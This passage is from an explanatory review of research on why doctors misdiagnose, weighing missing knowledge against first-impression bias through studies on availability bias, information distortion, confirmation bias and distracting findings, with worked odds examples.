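There is also evidence against this view. *Blink or think* analysed the keystrokes of 500 residents who took an American certification exam in internal medicine in 2010. They changed their answers to about 10 of the 80 diagnosis questions, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as likely as changes from right to wrong. Further thought seemed to help most with complex cases. But the gain can't have been large. Even if every change had been between a right and a wrong answer, a two-to-one ratio would have earned each resident only about three extra marks out of 80. The residents also chose which answers to reconsider, so these were probably the ones they already doubted.

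In *Time pressure in diagnosing written clinical cases*, Hooftman, Olson and colleagues start from earlier findings that time pressure and time limits affect accuracy. These findings are compatible with the Canadian trial if doctors need a minimum amount of time and gain little from having more.

*Deciding about fast and slow decisions*, a commentary on the dispute, questions whether response time is the right measure. Intuition is usually fast and analysis usually slow, but speed alone does not distinguish them, and most clinical decisions do not depend on very short response times. It suggests that ease and accuracy depend on how characteristic the patient's symptoms are. A textbook case of pneumonia is quick to diagnose and hard to get wrong, but a doctor may also be quick to misdiagnose an aspirin overdose that looks like pneumonia.

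The speed studies are good evidence against the idea that haste causes most errors, or that telling doctors to be careful will prevent them, but much weaker evidence against the Einstellung effect. Bilalić's chess players also said they were looking for a better move, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they had already found. If a first idea directs the search, a doctor who spends 30% longer on a case may spend the extra time on the same idea. Missing knowledge and the Einstellung effect therefore both predict that telling doctors to slow down will do little good. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers need cases with a tempting wrong answer and a measure of what each doctor knows.

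### Knowing what tells two diseases apart

In a 2020 experiment, Mamede and colleagues tried to induce availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, for example after a recent case. They then tested whether this bias misled doctors who knew the discriminating features, the findings that separate one disease from another that looks like it.

Sixty-two internal medicine residents at a Rotterdam hospital completed three tasks, which the researchers presented as unrelated studies. In the first, they read cases with a suggested diagnosis and rated how likely it was to be right. Half saw hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, and the other half saw a heart attack and a brain disorder caused by vitamin deficiency. Then everyone diagnosed the same eight new patients. Four had symptoms resembling the first pair of diseases and four the second, but all eight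 had something else. One patient who seemed to have inflammatory bowel disease, for instance, really had coeliac disease. Each resident was therefore at risk of being misled on four cases and served as a comparison on the other four.

The last task measured knowledge. The name of a disease appeared on a screen, followed by 24 findings one at a time, and the resident had up to two seconds to decide whether each finding went with the disease. Mamede and colleagues scored only the discriminating findings and divided the residents into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. Both halves had practiced for about three and a half years and reported equal experience with the diseases.

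The table shows how often residents gave one of the look-alike diagnoses, on average, out of four cases.

| Residents | After seeing the look-alike disease | Without having seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower knowledge | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Higher knowledge | 0.35 | 0.52 |

After seeing the look-alike disease, the less knowledgeable residents made nearly three times as many of these errors as the others. Both groups spent the same time on those cases, about 80 seconds each, so the more knowledgeable residents did not do better by thinking longer. Both groups spent about four seconds more on a case when they had recently seen its look-alike, as though they sensed something was wrong, but only those who knew the features that distinguish the two diseases seem to have benefited.

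This is the best evidence for the view that knowledge, rather than a way of thinking, determines whether a doctor goes wrong, but it has some weaknesses. The recent case had no clear effect on the residents as a whole, and even in the lower half the rise from 0.61 to 0.97 could be chance (p = 0.06). The bias was mild, and the experiment can't show whether knowledge would protect against a stronger one. Mamede and colleagues also measured knowledge after the diagnoses and did not assign it at random, so the higher group may have differed in other ways. Trials that teach such features address that problem, and Mamede and colleagues report that the teaching in one of them, *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, reduced susceptibility to the bias.

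The right-hand column of the table fits poorly with the view that errors come only from missing knowledge. On that view, someone who knows how coeliac disease differs from inflammatory bowel disease should confuse them less often under any conditions. Yet without the misleading case, the two groups made about the same number of these errors. Knowledge made a clear difference only when the wrong diagnosis was fresh in the resident's mind. Mamede and colleagues suggest that most errors may come from missing knowledge and bias acting together.

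### When to keep the first diagnosis

A doctor who stops at the first good explanation may also be behaving sensibly. Bilalić and colleagues concede that searching for an alternative seems inefficient when an adequate answer is at hand. They cite Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, who argued that people in complex situations look for a solution that is good enough, since the best one may be out of reach. A doctor with a full waiting room has to stop searching at some point, and every extra test costs money and may turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests.

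A doctor can't be sure that a diagnosis is good enough and has to judge how probable it is. *Heuristics and biases* (1999), an article on errors in clinical reasoning, describes diagnosis as using imperfect information to revise an opinion. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising it, and is easiest to apply with odds and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is under one diagnosis than under another. The doctor starts with the odds between two diseases and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio for each new finding.

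This example and its numbers are invented. A woman has a cough, a slight fever and a sharp pain in her chest when she breathes in. Her doctor has seen a lot of pneumonia this month and thinks of it at once. The main alternative is a blood clot in the lung. Given what the doctor knows so far, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of pneumonia.

Her chest X-ray is clear. Suppose that a clear X-ray is three times as likely with a clot as with pneumonia. The odds in favor of pneumonia then drop from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1. Pneumonia is still more likely, so the doctor is right to keep it as the leading diagnosis even though the X-ray points the other way. Out of 100 such patients, 75 would have pneumonia and 25 a clot. A reviewer who saw only the 25 with clots might accuse the doctor of ignoring the X-ray, although the doctor had weighed it correctly.

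Then the doctor notices that the woman's left calf is swollen. Suppose this is six times as likely with a clot as with pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia versus a clot go from 3:1 to 3:6. A clot is now twice as likely as pneumonia, and the doctor should change the leading diagnosis.

A doctor who gives both findings too little weight might think that a clear X-ray is equally common in both diseases, a ratio of 1, and that a swollen calf is only three times as likely with a clot. The odds against a clot would then stay at 9 to 1 after the X-ray and fall to 3 to 1 after the calf. This doctor has considered both findings and done the arithmetic correctly, but still keeps the wrong diagnosis.

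| | Correct ratios | Odds, pneumonia to clot | Ratios as misread | Odds, pneumonia to clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | 9 to 1 | – | 9 to 1 |
| Clear X-ray | 3 | 3 to 1 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Swollen calf | 6 | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 to 1 |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent, meaning that among patients with the same disease, one finding doesn't make the other more likely. A swollen calf and a painful calf would largely be the same piece of evidence, so a doctor who multiplied both ratios would count it twice.

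Few doctors do this calculation at the bedside, but their estimates can still be consistent or inconsistent with the rule. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* treats anchoring as a departure from the rule. One cause is giving too little weight to new information that does not support the first impression, as the second doctor does.

*Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* describes an experiment in which 55 residents read different versions of four written cases. Some versions included typical features of a disease that did not help to distinguish it from its rivals. Such a feature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimated probability of the disease. Other versions supplied a high or low starting figure. The researchers expected residents who relied on shortcuts to give higher estimates in response to the uninformative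 features or the high starting figure, and they concluded that residents do use shortcuts. In the invented case, the woman's cough might have this effect if it were equally common in both diseases, because it fits pneumonia and so feels like evidence for it.

### When to test for a less likely disease

The doctor in the example was right to think pneumonia more likely after the X-ray, but would have been wrong to send the woman home with antibiotics. A blood clot in the lung can kill, and at that point she had a 25% chance of having one. The decision about what to do next depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on how likely each diagnosis is.

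A simple calculation gives the point at which a test becomes worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability of the dangerous disease, *M* the harm of missing it and *T* the harm of the test, including its cost, its risks and any false alarms. If the test finds every case and treatment then prevents the harm, testing is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > *T*, or *p* > *T* ÷ *M*

Suppose missing a clot is 50 times as bad as doing an unnecessary scan. The threshold for scanning is then 1 in 50, or 2%. The woman's chance of a clot was already 10% when the doctor first thought of pneumonia, so she should have had a scan before anyone looked at her X-ray or calf. If the scan found only 80% of clots, the threshold would rise to 2.5%, still well below her 10%. A patient whose chance of a clot was one in a thousand would be better off without the scan.

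Medical students learn a version of this rule. *Clinical Reasoning*, a university textbook, tells them to list the most likely or most lethal causes in their differential diagnosis and use it to choose further tests.

In the forest ranger's case, Croskerry fell short of it. By his own account, about half of such heart attacks do not show on an electrocardiogram. If nearly everyone with harmless chest pain has a normal tracing, a normal result is about twice as likely without a heart attack as with one, so it roughly halves the odds of a heart attack. To use invented figures, a fit man in his forties might have a 4% chance of a heart attack before the test and a 2% chance after it, which is still far from "about zero" when the disease can be fatal.

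The threshold also limits the argument from efficiency. Stopping at a good enough answer is sensible when the remaining possibilities are very unlikely or fairly harmless. But if one of them is lethal and easy to test for, failing to test for it can be a serious mistake, even when the doctor has good reasons to think another diagnosis is the most probable.

### Errors by doctors who had the knowledge

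Errors by doctors who demonstrably knew enough to avoid them are the hardest for the knowledge view to explain. Harrison Alter diagnosed pneumonia in a patient with aspirin poisoning, a condition he had learned thoroughly and recognised as soon as a colleague named it. One case proves little, but Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, found signs of such errors in a group of 34 residents.

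Each resident diagnosed four written cases quickly, with a word puzzle to do next that was meant to discourage long thought. For another four, they followed a set procedure in which they wrote down a first diagnosis, listed the findings for and against it, named alternatives, did the same for each of those, and then made a final choice. The researchers varied which cases were diagnosed by which method. Five experienced specialists later judged the answers without knowing which method had produced them. The specialists also identified the salient distracting findings, which are striking details that suggest a particular wrong diagnosis. For example, if a patient with an overactive thyroid and weak muscles takes a cholesterol drug, a doctor might wrongly suspect that the drug damaged the muscles.

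| Residents' diagnoses | Quick method | Reflective method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58 | 71 |
| Plausible but incorrect | 25 | 29 |
| Entirely wrong, matching a distracting finding | 29 | 16 |
| Entirely wrong for other reasons | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 136 | 136 |

The reflective procedure gave the residents no new medical facts. If it produced 13 more correct diagnoses, they must already have had the knowledge for those diagnoses but failed to use it when they worked quickly. Errors that matched a distracting finding also fell by 13, and the other categories hardly changed. Mamede and colleagues conclude that a striking detail can distract and mislead a doctor who knows enough to solve the case.

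The same table also supports Norman's view. With the quick method, 78 of the 136 diagnoses were not fully correct. Reflection reduced that to 65, so it corrected only about one in six. Missing knowledge, along with ambiguous case details, could account for most of the rest. Fifty medical students who had not yet begun clinical training took the same test and gained nothing from reflection, presumably because they had little relevant knowledge to draw on. The one-in-six figure is rough because reflection may not bring out everything a doctor knows. The specialists also chose the distracting findings after the residents had answered, so the analysis does not directly prove that those findings caused the errors.

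Against the argument from expertise, Mamede and colleagues say that doctors find it harder to revise a wrong first diagnosis as they gain experience, so distracting findings may mislead experienced doctors more than residents.

*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) directly disputes Norman's claim that missing knowledge is the primary cause of diagnostic error. It also observes that the steps of a doctor's reasoning happen fast, seldom appear in the notes and may not be clear even to the doctor. This makes missing knowledge as hard to detect as bias. Reviewers of real errors usually blame faulty reasoning, but they know how each case ended, which affects what they see.

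Defenders of the knowledge view can argue that knowledge comes in degrees. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) still regard lack of knowledge as the basis of susceptibility to bias, although their students diagnosed cases less accurately when the text contained a distracting finding. Some students evidently knew enough to recognise a disease without the distracting finding, but not enough to recognise it with the finding present. The chess results also fit this explanation. Most Masters found the short checkmate only when the familiar one was unavailable, while half of the stronger International Masters found it when both were possible.

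This defence brings the two views close together. Norman and colleagues now attribute errors to a lack of *access* to knowledge. A chess Master who can't see a move while thinking of another also temporarily lacks access to it. If that counts as missing knowledge, then every Einstellung effect is a case of missing knowledge, and the theory no longer rules anything out. The theory remains a real alternative only if it implies that the doctor would have failed even without the first diagnosis.

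Researchers can check whether an error came from missing knowledge. In the invented case, the second doctor treated a clear X-ray as if it meant nothing. A researcher could ask that doctor, away from any patient, how much more often a clear X-ray goes with a clot than with pneumonia. An answer of "no more often" would reveal a gap in knowledge. If the doctor says "three times as often" and still treats the X-ray as neutral in a woman who seems to have pneumonia, the doctor knew the difference, and the first diagnosis has changed how the doctor reads the evidence.

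## Does a first diagnosis change how later findings are read?

A doctor who never learned what a clear X-ray means will undervalue it in every patient, whichever disease came to mind first. Suppose researchers randomly split doctors into two groups, lead one to suspect pneumonia and the other to suspect a clot, and then show everyone the same X-ray. If each group reads it as support for its own diagnosis, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because both groups know about the same amount. The view that a first diagnosis captures attention predicts this difference.

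The two halves may still reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake, because they start from different odds. But they should give the X-ray the same likelihood ratio. Final diagnoses alone can't show whether doctors used the starting odds sensibly or distorted the ratio, so in the most informative studies, researchers ask doctors about each finding separately.

With photographs, X-rays and physical signs, the doctor first has to decide whether the finding is there at all. It makes sense to be more willing to accept a faint shadow on an X-ray as real if the patient has a cough. But it is a mistake to then treat the shadow as independent evidence for the disease the doctor already suspected, because that counts the same suspicion twice.

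### Seeing the signs of a suggested disease

Geoff Norman, who now argues that errors come from missing knowledge, helped produce some of the earliest evidence that a suggestion changes what doctors see. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, showed expert and novice radiologists X-ray films of patients who either were normal or had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways in the lungs. Each film came with a clinical history. For the films that were hard to read, the researchers invented normal and abnormal histories and distributed them evenly across the films. The history affected both the diagnosis and which features the radiologists rated as present.

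Ignorance of bronchiolitis can't explain why the history made a difference. But relying on the history is partly sensible when a film is truly ambiguous.

*On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* tested whether context affects how often people notice even obvious signs. Medical students and experts looked at head-and-shoulders photographs, three quarters of them from textbooks, that each showed a key sign of the patient's illness. Both groups' diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20% when someone described the sign to them, although it was in full view. They evidently knew what the signs meant but had not always noticed them. Both groups also reported more of these signs when the context pointed to the correct diagnosis.

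Leblanc, Brooks and Norman (2002), in *Believing is seeing*, examined how a diagnostic hypothesis influences people's interpretation of the features they see. *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, a thesis from McMaster, describes a series of experiments on the same question. The researcher suggested either the correct diagnosis or an alternative, and participants then looked at photographs of patients or at electrocardiograms and identified the signs. The suggestion changed how often they reported the relevant signs and how they identified ambiguous ones. As a hypothetical example, a participant might call a full face "swollen" after a suggestion of kidney disease and "overweight" after a suggestion of diabetes.

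In some of the experiments, the researcher then suggested a second, competing diagnosis. This strongly affected the participants' conclusions, but they did not reinterpret the signs. Similarly, a doctor might give up a diagnosis but keep the description of the patient that it produced. If the notes say "swollen face", the next doctor sees that interpretation but not the suspected diagnosis that led to it.

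These experiments show that a suggestion changes how people read the same image, but they don't pass the two-part test. They compare a correct suggestion with a wrong one, and a correct suggestion may improve performance as much as a wrong one harms it. To show that the wrong suggestion blocked the answer, the researchers would also need to know how participants did without one.

In a laboratory imitation of diagnosis, reported in *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, Hannah and Brooks (2006) gave participants explicit rules for sorting unambiguous items into categories, without time pressure. Before sorting each item, participants judged how likely it was to belong to a suggested category, and making this judgement was enough to bias them substantially towards the suggestion. Missing knowledge is a weak explanation for the bias, because the participants had the rules. However,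 they weren't diagnosing real patients.

### How researchers calculate distortion

When findings are given in writing, a physician only has to decide what they mean, not whether they are present. In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) measured information distortion, in which a physician reads a neutral or contrary finding as support for the leading diagnosis. They gave 102 family physicians three cases, each with two possible diagnoses, such as diabetes or depression in a tired patient. Each case opened with a "steer", information that strongly favoured one of the two. Neutral findings followed one at a time. After each, the physician rated which diagnosis it favoured and then said which diagnosis now seemed more likely.

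A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, outside the cases, so that they had no leading diagnosis to defend. Their average rating serves as the baseline. The distortion of a finding is

*D* = *s* × (*r* − *c*)

where *r* is the physician's rating, *c* is the control group's average, and *s* is +1 or −1, depending on which diagnosis the physician favoured just before seeing the finding. A positive result means that the rating moved towards the favourite. In this invented example, the scale runs from −10 (favours depression) to +10 (favours diabetes), and the control group gave the finding an average of +1.

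| Physician's leading diagnosis | Rating of the finding | Difference from control | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Depression | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Depression | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Depression | +2 | +1 | −1 |

Physicians distorted the findings, and more so when they believed more strongly in the leading diagnosis. The distortion was modest. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, recalculated it for the neutral findings in two of the cases and got an average of 1.38 points on the 21-point scale.

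Part of this could still reflect differences in what the control physicians happened to know about these findings. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, addressed that possibility by using each physician as his or her own control. Eighty-five family physicians rated separately, from 0 to 10, how far each finding supported each diagnosis. They did this twice, a month apart, once with the findings in the cases and once with them in scrambled order. Having a favourite diagnosis lowered the support they saw for the rival by 0.82 points but hardly changed the support they saw for the favourite (0.09 points, well within chance). An earlier experiment with a separate control group gave much the same result.

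This experiment holds knowledge more nearly constant than any other of its kind. The same physician saw less support for a disease when another disease was the leading diagnosis. This confirms the mechanism behind the Einstellung effect in practising doctors, but it doesn't show the full effect. Both diagnoses were on the screen throughout, so the physicians didn't have to think of the right one, and the neutral findings had no right answer to miss.

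Some of the distortion could also come from physicians using context correctly. The control condition removes the other information about the patient along with the leading diagnosis. Poor sleep may suggest depression on its own, but diabetes in a man who gets up four times a night to urinate. The researchers chose findings that were meant to favour neither diagnosis, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

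The tendency to mark down the rival diagnosis may partly come from the form the physicians filled in. Nurek and Kostopoulou asked fifty family physicians to think aloud while rating findings. Those who rated each diagnosis on its own scale said that a finding did not support the rival 26% of the time, compared with 7% for those who used a single scale from one diagnosis to the other. Nurek and Kostopoulou point out that a doctor at work may never rate a finding at all.

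### What happens to the final diagnosis

The last of the three cases opened with findings that suggested one diagnosis and ended with findings that suggested another. Other physicians saw the two sets in reverse order, so everyone finished with the same information. In 2012, 56% of the physicians who initially favored the diagnosis suggested by the opening findings still favored it at the end, and those who had distorted the evidence more were more likely to stick with it.

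The 56% figure is only weak evidence of stubbornness. The researchers had steered half the physicians each way, so if order made no difference, about half of those who ended with a preference would still have the one they were steered toward. In the two experiments that Nurek and colleagues reported in 2014, 33% and 35% of physicians ended up favouring the diagnosis they had been steered toward, while 54% favoured its rival both times. The later findings had counted for more than the earlier ones. A first diagnosis can therefore measurably distort how doctors read later findings, even though most still change their minds when those findings point to another diagnosis.

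Distortion probably matters more when the evidence stays ambiguous. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (2009), Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney gave 84 family physicians a patient with chest pain that could have come from the heart or from a muscle. Those who decided on a pulled muscle played down important findings that the others took as evidence of a heart problem. Most were fairly or very certain of their diagnosis. But the physicians chose their own diagnoses, so the two groups may also have differed in what they knew.

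The same limitation applies to *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo, 2016). The researchers gave 148 family physicians a case that might be either a common, harmless disease or a rare, serious one. The available findings could not rule out the serious disease, so the patient needed a specialist. Physicians could ask for as many findings as they liked. The diagnosis they chose first strongly predicted the one they chose last, and distortion fully accounted for that link in the researchers' statistical model. Of the physicians who settled on the harmless disease, 70% did not refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who settled on the serious one. Both groups had asked for about the same number of findings, so the physicians who did not refer the patient had apparently read the findings differently.

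### Do doctors search for what confirms the diagnosis?

Doctors can also keep a first diagnosis from being challenged by choosing what to ask. Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation bias* (2011) with 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students in Germany. The case described a 65-year-old retired accountant who had apparently taken an overdose of sleeping pills and was often close to tears. It was written to suggest severe depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists chose that diagnosis over the correct one, Alzheimer's disease.

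They then saw twelve one-line summaries, six pointing to Alzheimer's and six to depression, and could ask for the full text behind any of them. The full texts, however, gave strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression. Mendel and colleagues counted a search as confirming if it included more items for the person's first diagnosis than against it.

| Psychiatrists' search | Number | Wrong final diagnosis |
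|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Balanced | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Disconfirming | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| All | 75 | 31 (41%) |

The 70% error rate often cited as the effect of confirmation bias comes from only ten psychiatrists, who looked mainly for evidence supporting their first diagnosis. Seven of them reached the wrong final diagnosis. The full group of psychiatrists asked for more evidence against their first diagnosis than for it, and 59% finished with the right answer after nearly all had started with the wrong one. Of the 31 wrong final diagnoses, 24 came from psychiatrists whose search was balanced or aimed mainly at disconfirming their first diagnosis. If the ten who sought confirmation had been wrong only as often as those who searched evenly, there would have been about two fewer errors.

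The experiment doesn't meet the two-part test. Mendel and colleagues did not give the case to anyone without its misleading opening, so some of the 31 might have missed Alzheimer's disease anyway. The psychiatrists also chose how to search, and the less experienced ones searched in a confirming way more often. Those who knew less about dementia may also have been less inclined to look for it. Medical students were more likely than psychiatrists to search in a confirming way (25% compared with 13%), though that difference could be due to chance.

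### A heart attack with the wrong label

*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021) comes closer to passing the test. In a simulated emergency room, 156 fourth-year medical students from the University of Basel each saw the same patient alone. The patient was a mannequin representing a 49-year-old man having a heart attack, and an experienced physician spoke for him through a loudspeaker. He began by saying that his family doctor had sent him in. Depending on the student's group, he said the doctor had judged the problem to be an emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The only other difference was that students who heard the wrong diagnosis had five minutes instead of four. The researchers then repeated the trial with 44 physicians, leaving out the group that heard the correct diagnosis.

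| | No diagnosis | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who named a heart attack | 92% | 94% | 27% |
| Students who named it or ordered a full electrocardiogram | 98% | 96% | 54% |
| Physicians who named a heart attack | 95% | – | 65% |
| Physicians who named it or ordered a full electrocardiogram | 100% | – | 91% |

The scoring was generous, because an answer counted as correct even if it mentioned a heart attack only as one possibility. Almost three quarters of the students who heard the wrong diagnosis did not mention a heart attack at all, while students who heard no suggestion nearly always identified it.

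Like Luchins's jar experiment, this study passes both parts of the test for groups but not for individuals. The result for physicians is less exact than it looks because the researchers stopped that part early, with 44 of about 80 planned participants, after an interim check supported the hypothesis. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate the effect.

Among the students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who overcame it did no better than those who didn't on a short written test of heart attack knowledge, in which each student listed the typical symptoms before the simulation. Students who had written that the pain is pressing, or that it spreads, were no more likely than the others to ask this patient about it, yet the students who did ask were much more likely to reach the right diagnosis. Some students therefore knew the relevant symptoms but didn't use that knowledge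 with the patient. The list may have tested only textbook learning, however, so differences in experience could still explain who overcame the wrong diagnosis. The smaller loss among the physicians is consistent with that explanation.

We can learn less from the trial about how people read findings. The man mentioned his pressing pain and its spread to the left elbow only if asked, and many students may have gone wrong because they never heard about them. The wrong label also came from a family doctor, whose opinion a student has some reason to treat as evidence. Students given the wrong label typically asked only one question about symptoms or risk factors specific to an embolism. They would probably have asked more if they had been trying to confirm it, so many seem to have simply accepted the family doctor's opinion.

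People also defer to written suggestions. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 38 Dutch residents read eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and had 75 seconds to agree or disagree. They accepted 80% of the correct suggestions and, according to the paper, 52% of the wrong ones, although its reported scores imply about 41%. In an earlier pilot study, 15 similar participants saw the same cases without suggestions and correctly diagnosed 82% of those later paired with a wrong suggestion. The wrong suggestions therefore seem to have misled people who could have diagnosed the cases correctly without them. But the residents only had to agree or disagree, so we can't tell from their answers whether they misread the findings or trusted the suggestion.

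### The role of confidence

Kourtidis and colleagues studied how doctors read later findings after forming the first diagnosis themselves, and how much their confidence in it matters. In their first experiment, 194 family physicians in England each read short descriptions of two patients, one with chest pain and one short of breath. For each patient, they gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They then read further information that fitted the likely first diagnosis but could also suggest others. For one patient, they also saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses before the new information.

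Physicians changed their diagnosis in 48% of cases. If a first diagnosis usually kept doctors from considering others, far fewer should have changed theirs, especially as the new information did not contradict it. The figure is somewhat inflated because Kourtidis and colleagues counted adding a second diagnosis as a change. The physicians were also only moderately certain initially, averaging just under 6 out of 10. The list made no significant difference: physicians changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with it and 47% without it.

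Each extra point of certainty lowered the odds of a change by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.80). By a rough calculation from the averages, a physician who rated their certainty 3 out of 10 would change about 64% of the time, and one who rated it 9 out of 10 would change about 31% of the time.

The second experiment tested how physicians searched for and interpreted information. The 248 participants saw one patient with chest pain and one with constipation. Each description came in two versions, one pointing to a harmless disease and the other to a serious one. Participants could then ask for up to seven more findings, and they rated how far each one supported their own diagnosis. These findings were the same in both versions, and the researchers had meant them to be neutral. Participants who were more certain asked for fewer findings, rated those they received as more supportive, listed fewer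 alternatives and changed their diagnosis less often.

The ratings also differed sharply between versions. Among physicians who had no list, the findings about the constipated patient scored an average of 7.3 out of 10 as support for irritable bowel syndrome, but only 3.2 as support for bowel cancer. The first diagnosis could have distorted how physicians read the findings, but the findings may also have been less neutral than the researchers intended. One was that the patient had no blood in the stool, which fits irritable bowel syndrome better than cancer. Each physician rated only his or her own diagnosis, and there was no control group to supply a baseline, so the experiment can't separate distortion from good judgement.

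Physicians changed 17% of their diagnoses in this experiment, compared with 48% in the first. The new findings gave them little reason to reconsider, which alone may explain the lower rate.

In their third experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues tested whether a list reassures doctors who find their own diagnosis on it. They gave a new group of physicians the same cases, but left the most likely diagnosis off the list. These physicians changed their diagnosis in 19% of cases, compared with 9% for those whose list had included it. Physicians with no list had changed theirs in 18% of cases, about as often as those with the shortened list. Higher certainty was again associated with fewer changes. Trials of decision software have tested such lists under more realistic conditions.

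None of the three experiments meets the two-part test, because none measured whether a first diagnosis kept anyone from a correct answer. They show that confident doctors change their minds less, and Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that lowering confidence might improve diagnosis. That doesn't follow directly, because a doctor with perfect judgement would also change less often when more certain. The doctor who thought pneumonia nine times as likely as a clot was right to keep that diagnosis after the clear X-ray, but a doctor who had started at 2 to 1 should have dropped it, because the same X-ray would have moved the odds to 2 to 3. Some physicians may also have been confident because they knew more.

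Testing whether confidence itself changes how people read findings requires varying it deliberately, as Leblanc (1996) did with novices in *Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis and Feature Detection*. Novices who had a diagnosis in mind reported more of its signs than those who didn't, regardless of how strongly they believed in it. The later McMaster thesis had a similar result. Making a suggestion more or less credible had a large effect on people's conclusions but a small one on the signs they reported. If practising doctors behave the same way, persuading them to doubt a diagnosis may change their conclusions without much changing what they see in the patient.

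## Do doctors stop looking, or look in the wrong place?

In the distortion experiments, doctors were shown every finding and asked for an opinion on each. At work, a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind may skim the remaining findings or never get to them. Researchers have proposed three ways a misleading first idea could lead to a wrong answer, and they try to distinguish between these by timing doctors and tracking their eye movements.

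In early stopping, which is premature closure in the literal sense, the doctor accepts the first diagnosis and gives the rest of the case less thought. In competition, the doctor thinks of both the wrong diagnosis and the right one, and goes back and forth before choosing the wrong one. In the account Bilalić and colleagues drew from chess, the first idea holds the doctor's attention, so the doctor keeps working but mainly studies the findings that fit it.

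| What goes wrong | Time spent on the case | Where the doctor looks |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Shorter | Briefly at everything after the first idea |
| Competition | Longer | At findings for both diagnoses |
| Attention held by the first idea | About the same | Mostly at findings for the wrong diagnosis |

Timing doctors or tracking their eye movements would not identify a doctor who looks at the decisive finding for as long as anyone else but misreads it.

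### A distracting detail placed early, late or nowhere

Al Essa and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to distinguish early stopping from competition. They used salient distracting findings, as Mamede and colleagues had done with residents in 2012, but presented every case in three versions, with the distracting finding at the beginning, at the end or left out, to measure the finding's own effect.

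One case describes a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in his upper abdomen. He had surgery for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has checked recently whether it has come back. He also has a history of heavy drinking. On examination he has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, a liver with an irregular surface, swollen ankles and shrunken testicles. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. The old cancer is the distracting finding, and the researchers counted a diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error that matched it.

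The participants were 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun clinical training. Each diagnosed 12 cases, four in each version, and saw no case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long the student spent on each. The researchers divided these times by the number of words because the texts differed in length. Two judges gave each diagnosis 1 point if it was correct, half a point if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

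| | No distracting finding | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors matching the distracting finding | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Seconds per word, history | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Seconds per word, physical examination | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Seconds per word, laboratory results | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

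An early distracting finding made students faster and less accurate. Competition should have slowed them down, so this result favours the explanation that they stopped looking early. The students also made the specific mistake that the finding suggested, rather than just becoming confused. These errors rose about two and a half times, from 0.13 to 0.33. The paper's text puts the increase at around 60%, but that is the percentage decrease from 0.33 to 0.13.

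The time saved was small. At these average speeds, a student would read the case's roughly 170 words in 74 seconds instead of 83. The largest saving was on the physical examination screen, which in the cirrhosis case contains the signs of liver disease. The differences on the laboratory screen could be due to chance.

The errors in the late version are harder to explain by early stopping, because students had read nearly everything else before they met the distracting finding. They also read at about their normal speed. Yet their accuracy still fell to 0.17, and they made almost as many matching errors as students who met the finding early. The difference in accuracy between the two versions could be due to chance. A distracting finding can therefore mislead students who have not skimped on the reading, and the experiment doesn't establish that skimping made matters worse. Al Essa and colleagues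 compared average times between versions but didn't report whether students went wrong more often on the cases they read fastest.

The results also don't entirely rule out competition between diagnoses. The times appear to cover only the three screens of findings, and a student torn between two diagnoses might hesitate most afterwards, when asked for an answer.

The students were novices and found the cases very hard, scoring only 0.27 out of a possible 1 even without a distracting finding. They presumably lost the other 0.73 largely because they didn't know the diseases. An early distracting finding lowered their score by a further 0.16, a much smaller loss. According to Al Essa and colleagues, the accuracy and error results resemble earlier ones from residents, but the similarity doesn't extend to reading time, the new measure.

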